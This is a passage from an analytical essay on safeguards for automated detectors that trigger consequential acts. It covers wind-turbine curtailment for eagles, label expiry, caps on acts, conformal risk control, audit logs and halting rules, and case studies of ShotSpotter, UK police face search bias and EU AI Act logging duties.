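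Nobody can share pictures from a disabled account, so keeping the account disabled for ten months would have protected almost as well as deleting it. Google would have had to store the data and handle the suspected images lawfully, which is a small burden. Google now says it reviews up to two appeals, allows more information in the second, and reinstates the account if an appeal succeeds. This is an improvement only if the data still exists when the police finish investigating.

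#### Stopping turbines for eagles

Stopping a wind turbine is reversible and loses only some electricity, while failing to stop one can kill an eagle, so the operator should accept many false alarms. At Manzana, the recorded stops would have totalled about 355 hours across 21 turbines, or roughly 0.2% of their time in a year. Only 13 stop orders were for eagles that entered the space swept by the blades. Even if every turbine would otherwise have run at its full 1.5 megawatts, the lost output is about 41 megawatt-hours per such order, worth some $2,000 at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour. That seems cheap for protecting an eagle, although not every eagle that enters the space would be hit.

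Stops also add wear to turbines. *Mitigating wildlife collisions with wind turbines* (Kuzovnikova, Whale and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 2,000 stops a year may increase long-term fatigue damage to a tower's base by about 50%. Manzana averaged about 320 stop orders per turbine, and the same formula gives an increase of roughly 7% for that number.

A stop also has to come in time. A golden eagle flies at about 13 metres a second, so it covers 780 metres in the minute that Manzana's turbines need to slow down. Kuzovnikova and colleagues put the average detection range of four independently tested camera systems at 578 metres. (IdentiFlight can track birds up to 1,000 metres away.)

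Researchers still disagree about whether automatically stopping wind turbines saves many eagles. McClure, Roleck and colleagues (2021), in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, reported an 82% fall in deaths at a site in Wyoming. Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, replied that errors had inflated both the effect and its precision. Their corrected estimate was a 50% fall, but the interval ran from an 89% fall to a 159% rise. The original team defended its result in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (2023). Deaths are too rare at any one site for a few years of data to settle the question.

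Because eagle deaths are rare, it is easy to claim that a safeguard works. In RenewEconomy's *Wind farm bird protection continues to cut eagle deaths*, a manager at the Cattle Hill wind farm in Tasmania said in 2025 that an upgraded system had prevented any deaths for more than a year and a half, while reducing generation by less than 1%. A compliance report later showed that a turbine had killed an eagle there in October 2024.

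### Holds, expiry dates and cancellations

A hold delays an act so that somebody can object. It works only if someone who might know the label is wrong hears about it and has the power to stop the act. The hold also has to last long enough to find out whether the label is correct. A 30-day hold before deleting Mark's account would have ended months before the police finished investigating, so it is safer to end a hold when the answer arrives than on a fixed date. If the label is correct, the target may escape or do more harm during the hold. That risk matters little for a disabled account and a great deal for a lethal heart rhythm.

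An expiry date stops people from acting on a label that nobody has rechecked. The label should expire when its probability of being right falls to the required probability T. If that probability starts at p₀ and a share d of such cases changes each year, this happens after t years, where

t = ln(T/p₀) / ln(1 − d)

The military site record in the earlier example, with a p₀ of 0.99 and a T of 0.909, lasts about four years if 2% of sites change use each year, but only ten months if 10% do. 10,000 such records would need about 2,400 rechecks a year in the first case and about 12,000 in the second. If analysts can't keep up, real targets will drop off the list until someone rechecks them.

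Unlike a warning, an expiry date on a label blocks the act once the date passes. CNN's sources said commanders set aside alerts about old records before the Minab strike. Commanders could still get around an expiry date by renewing labels in bulk, so the system should require new, dated evidence for each renewal.

A detector's permission to act can also expire. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes that a payment system may approve or block payments automatically only while it has recent audit evidence. The method reports the age of the evidence and accounts for both the delay before fraud is discovered and the workload reviewers must share. Its result can be that no automation is authorised.

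When someone finds that a label is wrong, the cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert. As with corrections to copied records, the more people receive an alert, the more likely one of them is to miss the cancellation, as the principal did at Kenwood High School.

One safeguard is to require the device or person to fetch the current label immediately before acting. If no answer arrives, the action is not taken, so a lost message causes a missed target instead of a wrong act. If the connection is down 2% of the time, a device that poisons cats misses 2% of its chances, which hardly matters. A school with a real gunman could not accept the same risk of failing to respond.

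### Caps on the number of acts

A cap on the number of acts limits how many wrong ones can follow when a detector suddenly fails, whereas most safeguards reduce the chance that any one act is wrong. Suppose a network of poisoning devices normally fires five times a day, a fault raises this to 200, and somebody notices after three days. Without a cap, the devices fire 600 times in those three days. With a cap of 10 a day, they fire 30 times. If reaching the cap also locks the network until a person has inspected it, they fire only 10 times.

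The lock matters most at sites that people rarely visit. With a daily cap of 10 and no lock, a fault that went unnoticed for a year could still cause 3,650 firings. But if 25 real cats pass in one night, the cap lets 15 of them go free, and the lock then keeps the network off until somebody arrives. A cap also would not stop a fault that adds three wrong firings a day, which would stay below the limit indefinitely.

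The cap has to count acts across the whole system. McAfee's software needed to isolate only one file to disable a computer, so a limit of one file a day on each machine would not have helped. A limit on how many machines could quarantine the same file within an hour would have limited the damage. So would a staged release, in which the company sends an update to 1% of customers and waits a few hours before sending it to the rest. The other 99% would lack protection against the newest viruses for those hours, which matters little on most days but is serious during a fast outbreak.

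### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps the average loss below a chosen limit, even if the detector's scores are not calibrated. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which can be used here to limit the average loss from wrong acts.

- The operator collects n cases with known answers that the detector was not trained on.
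- The operator defines a loss for each case. Here it is 1 if the detector would act against a non-target, and 0 otherwise.
- The operator chooses a limit α, such as one wrong act per 1,000 cases.
- Starting from the strictest threshold, the operator lowers it for as long as

(wrong acts among the n cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next, unseen case as a wrong act. With 9,999 cases and a limit of 1 in 1,000, the threshold can fall until it allows 9 wrong acts. With fewer than 999 cases at the same limit, even a record with no wrong acts doesn't meet the condition, so the device must not act.

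The proof assumes that the loss never rises as the threshold becomes stricter and that the old and new cases are exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) describes exchangeability as the joint distribution staying the same when the cases are reordered in any way. The new case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most their average.

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the conformal method requires at least 9,999 cases, whereas the rule of three requires about 30,000. The conformal guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the sets of cases that the operator might have collected. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that the software missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points,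 so many splits must have exceeded 10%. An operator has only one set of cases, and for an irreversible act will usually want confidence that the limit holds for that set.

The limit also applies to the number of wrong acts per case, not to the share of acts that are wrong. If one case in 1,000 is a target and the detector finds them all, a limit of one wrong act per 1,000 cases allows half of its acts to be wrong. The basic method can't control that share directly, because a stricter threshold may remove right labels faster than wrong ones. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) offers a version that limits the average risk per case acted on. This version still requires exchangeable cases, and the paper warns that a system that declines too often loses much of its usefulness.

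Drift breaks the guarantee because the new cases no longer resemble the old ones. Suppose 1% of the animals at a site now belong to a species that was absent from the original cases, and the detector mistakes all of them for cats. The error rate could then reach about 1.1%, even though the promised limit was 0.1%. If only the mix of familiar animals has changed, the operator can correct for this by giving more weight to old cases of the kinds that are now common, but weighting can't correct for a species that was never in the data.

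Tests with real data show how large the failure can be. Most use conformal prediction, an older method that gives a set of possible labels meant to include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease models on patients from another hospital, and the sets included the right label only 22% to 25% of the time. Two of the models gave sets with a single label in nearly all cases, so their output looked certain even though it was mostly wrong. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that changing how common each class was could break the guarantee, even with the same kind of images.

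The drop in accuracy is easy to notice once the true answers are known, but without them it's hard to tell a harmless change in the data from a disastrous one. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the share of sets containing the right label ranged from 12% to 100% against a target of 90%. Standard tests for a change in the data detected one for every task, including those where the method still worked. A version of the method that adjusts as answers arrive restored the overall rate, but its sets became much less informative. A poisoning device would not fire when a set contained both "cat" and "quoll", so restoring the guarantee this way would cause it to miss cats.

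## Audit after the act

Some wrong acts will get past every safeguard, especially after a detector's surroundings change. An audit can find others already harmed by the same fault and stop it from causing another wrong act, but it can't bring back a dead animal or return five months spent in jail.

Finding related errors usually means checking what else the same cause could have affected. If a device poisoned a quoll because mud covered the device's lens, the operator should recheck every firing since somebody last saw the lens clean. If a database still lists a school as part of a naval base, analysts should look for other entries that cover former military land.

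An audit should also lead to corrected records, because a wrong record can cause a second wrong act. In January 2026 police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury after a face search matched him to a burglar. His photo was on file only because of an earlier mistaken arrest.

### What a log has to contain

An auditor can reconstruct a case only from what somebody recorded at the time.

| Item in the log | What nobody can establish without it |
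|---|---|
| Input, such as the image or the database entry as it then stood | Whether the evidence supported the label |
| Score and lower-ranked candidates | Whether the label was a close call |
| Threshold | Whether a stricter setting would have prevented the act |
| Software version | Which other cases the same fault may have affected |
| Who saw what, and when | Whether a reviewer ignored a warning or never received it |
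| Time taken | Whether the reviewer had a real chance to find the error |
| Other evidence checked | Whether anything independent supported the label |

In Angela Lipps's case, the input was missing, because Fargo's detectives were wrong about which photo the search had used. The software version matters because error rates differ between versions. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Britain's national police database was still using version 5.5 of its face search software, from 2020, although the developer had reached 5.9.

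The log should also cover cases in which nobody acted, because an auditor can't look for missed targets without them. It has to be kept for longer than errors take to surface. The ruling on Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit came about two years after his arrest, ID Tech reported. A police log kept for only six months would have been deleted long before then.

### A rule for halting the system

An operator should decide in advance how many wrongful acts will halt the system, because it is easy to dismiss each one as an exception when it happens. Suppose the operator tolerates one wrongful act per 1,000. Then 500 acts should produce 0.5 wrongful ones on average. If wrongful acts are independent, the chance of exactly k of them when m are expected is close to

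e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

If the number of wrongful acts follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = 0.5, the chances of zero, one and two wrongful acts are 60.7%, 30.3% and 7.6%. The chance of three or more is only 1.4%, so the system halts after the third until someone finds the cause.

| True rate of wrongful acts | Expected in 500 acts | Chance that the rule halts the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.4% |
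| 1 in 500 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 250 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 88% |

The rule usually catches a tenfold increase but rarely a doubling. If the act is very serious, the operator may prefer to halt after the first wrongful one. The operator would then halt in 39% of 500-act periods even when the detector meets the limit, which is acceptable only if halting does little harm.

Checking the count after every act doesn't change these figures, because the number of wrongful acts never falls. Starting a new count every 500 acts does change them, because an acceptable detector then has about a 13% chance of a needless halt over ten periods. The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable total chance of a needless halt by the number of periods. To keep the total below 5% over ten periods, each period can contribute at most 0.5%, so the system must halt at the fourth wrongful act instead of the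 third. The drawback is that a detector with a true rate of 1 in 100 then halts in only 73% of periods.

For a system with no planned end, a running score removes the need to choose the number of periods. The score starts at 1. Each wrongful act multiplies it by 10, because such an act is ten times as likely at a rate of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 1,000. Each right act multiplies it by 0.991. If the system halts when the score reaches 70, the chance that an acceptable detector ever halts is at most 1 in 70, however long it runs. But years of good performance push the score so low that the system would be slow to halt after a new fault.

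All these rules count only the wrongful acts that somebody discovers. If audits find half, the original rule has only a 46% chance of halting the detector with a rate of 1 in 100.

### Chicago's gunshot alerts

In Chicago, nobody could say how often the city's gunshot detector was wrong. ShotSpotter's microphones pick up loud noises, an algorithm flags those that may be gunfire, and an employee of the company listens to the recording before the alert goes to the police. (The city's auditors don't specify whether the algorithm uses machine learning.)

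In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the city's Office of Inspector General examined every alert that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. The auditors used the event number that dispatchers give each incident to link alerts to recorded outcomes and to officers' stop reports.

| | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Police responded | 50,176 | 100% |
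| No outcome on record | 8,346 | 16.6% |
| Outcome was a likely gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Matched to a report of a stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| Matched stop reports recorded a recovered gun | 152 | 0.3% |

The 9.1% figure treats missing outcomes as if police had found nothing. Among alerts with a recorded outcome, the share was 10.9%.

The auditors also found 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match any alert. They read 72 of these. In 13, an officer had responded to a particular alert but filed the stop under another event number. In 10, officers had cited the frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping or searching somebody, so unconfirmed alerts had added to the suspicion of people nearby.

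SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert isn't false just because police find no evidence, since a gunman may pick up the shell casings and witnesses may leave. The company claims a false positive rate of 0.5%.

The company is right that evidence of a shooting can be missing from dispatch records. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* (2021), which the company commissioned, used the same kind of records to study emergency calls reporting that someone had been shot. Only 49% of those calls ended with a gun-related outcome code. The code reflects what officers find at the scene, and nobody updates it if a victim later turns up at a hospital.

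Ignoring the few cases in which police find a gun after a false alert, one can write

share of alerts with a gun-related outcome = share of alerts that are real × share of real alerts that get such an outcome

The left side is 10.9%. If real alerts led to a gun-related outcome as often as those emergency calls did, about 22% of alerts would be real. If 99.5% of alerts were real, only 11% of the real ones would have led to such an outcome. Shots that hit nobody leave less evidence than shots that wound someone, so 22% is probably too low, but the records can't narrow the range much further.

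SoundThinking's 0.5% is no more reliable. According to Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, the company starts from possible errors that its clients report, so an alert counts as correct if officers find nothing and don't complain. Edgeworth Analytics found that the accuracy figure didn't seem to depend on how readily clients reported errors, but even the most diligent clients may report few of them. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) also judged the company's methods not rigorous enough. A better test would be to thoroughly search the sites of a random sample of alerts and check any available camera footage.

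New York's figures were similar to Chicago's. In *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations Where No Confirmed Shooting Occurred*, the city's comptroller reported that police could not confirm a shooting after 80% to 92% of alerts in the eight months examined. Under the contract, the city measured performance mainly by missed shootings, which gave the company a reason to report doubtful noises.

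Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, switched off ShotSpotter in September 2024. In a non-binding referendum in November 2026, more than 72% of voters supported restarting gunshot detection, and the council then voted 43 to 7 to press for a new contract, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. Johnson wants to test the technology first. The old data may not help him much, since CBS News reported in June that the city doesn't own what SoundThinking collected. A new contract could give the city the recordings and require a random check of alerts from the first day.

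### Britain's face search test

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against a national database of some 19 million custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory tested the machine-learning software they use in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It took photos of 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police photos, balanced by sex and ethnicity. The police photos included one of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and none in 3,914.

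With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows how the results changed with the threshold. The last four columns give the share of searches for an absent person that returned somebody else.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
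| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed these differences but created others. Among volunteers who were on file, the software then found 98% of those who were Asian, 91% of those who were white and 87% of those who were black.

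These percentages are for searches, so the 5.5% is not the chance that a black person on file will be wrongly matched. The test also used mostly good photos, and the real database is about a hundred times larger, so each image has many more potential lookalikes.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully argued for a low threshold, the more biased setup, after complaining that a more accurate one gave them fewer suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in the week before its statement of 5 December 2025, although it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

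### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

The association of police and crime commissioners in England and Wales said that no one was known to have suffered from the bias, but that this was "more by luck than design". Gould, Choudhury's solicitor, quotes the remark in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*.

Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, was working at his home in Southampton when officers arrested him over a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports that Choudhury has a beard and that he describes the man on camera as clean-shaven and about ten years younger. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. Police held him for nearly ten hours. According to Gould, the officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he wasn't the man in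 the footage.

Thames Valley Police, which had requested the arrest, apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. In a statement quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*, the force said the match had only provided intelligence and officers had relied on their "own visual assessment". For that assessment, officers compared the same two faces again. The officers who met Choudhury rejected the match at once.

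The laboratory's findings make it plausible that the software's bias contributed to the arrest, but one case can't establish that. An auditor would need the score, the threshold and the other candidates from the search, and none of these is public.

Police had first arrested him in 2021 after somebody assaulted him on a night out. They later deleted his DNA but kept his photo. According to Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, they have now taken a second photo, and he fears it will lead to more arrests. He is claiming damages from both forces and wants the police to disclose how many mistaken arrests have followed face searches.

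### Complaints and appeals as evidence

Complaints reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor way to count errors. A wrongful act is counted only if the victim learns that a detector was involved, complains, and can prove the mistake. If half of victims learn of it, a fifth of those complain, and half of the complaints succeed, the count includes one wrongful act in twenty. Complaints may also rise only because a newspaper has told more people what happened to them.

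The gravest errors are among the least likely to appear in an audit. The dead can't appeal, and their families may never learn why somebody chose the target. People in jail have little access to the records that would clear them, and nobody interviewed Lipps for five months. An animal killed by mistake leaves evidence only if somebody finds the body. Missed detections are absent too, since a woman whose scan was wrongly cleared has no reason to complain until she falls ill.

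A random audit can help estimate the share of wrongful acts that complaints miss. Suppose auditors examine a tenth of 5,000 acts and find 6 wrongful ones, which suggests about 60 in total. If 12 people have complained successfully, complaints have identified roughly one in five. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 55%, but even at 55%, complaints would miss nearly half of the wrongful acts.

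### Public incident databases

Incident databases mostly collect cases that journalists have already reported, so they have the same gaps as complaints, plus some of their own. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492*, which covers the strike on the school in Minab, is based on two press articles. An automatic classification lists AI as the main cause and files the strike under a lack of capability or robustness. But the known error was an outdated database entry, and one of the two articles is headlined "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing". A researcher who used such classifications to count strikes caused by AI failure would include this one.

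The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports automatically, can combine separate incidents in one entry. In *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing*, AI-generated text merges Lipps's arrest with the false gun alert at the Baltimore County school, although the two involved different detectors in different states. Someone counting entries would treat them as one incident.

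Neither database records how many acts were correct, so operators can't calculate an error rate from either. They can still use both to learn how similar systems have failed, provided someone reads the original reports.

### Logging and reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the logs to include at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result under Article 14(5). It doesn't list the score, the threshold or the other evidence checked. Companies that supply a system and organisations that use it must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for errors that surface as slowly as Osorio's.

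Users must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Users that search recorded images for faces must also report on that use every year. These reports could supply the total number of searches, which is missing from most discussions of wrongful arrests. Suppliers must collect data on how the system performs after they sell it.

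Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, suppliers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful arrest could therefore qualify, but the supplier may never learn of it unless the police report it. Suppliers must not alter the system in a way that could hamper an investigation before telling the authorities.

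The Act's high-risk duties, including the two-person check in Article 14(5), do not start until December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a strike like the one on Minab. The Pentagon investigated its own side in that strike and has not released the report.

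### Who can audit independently

Under the Act, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents and data, and in some cases source code. Data protection regulators generally have this role for police biometrics. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documents and, if these aren't enough to determine whether a breach occurred, ask for a test.

Elsewhere, audits are done by whoever has the legal power or a contract to do them. Chicago's Inspector General and New York's comptroller could examine police records without the vendor's permission. Edgeworth worked for the vendor and based its accuracy audit on the vendor's data. The National Physical Laboratory had no stake in the software it tested, but the Home Office had commissioned it to test only the algorithm. The test therefore left out human review, which Thames Valley Police relied on when it had Choudhury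 arrested.
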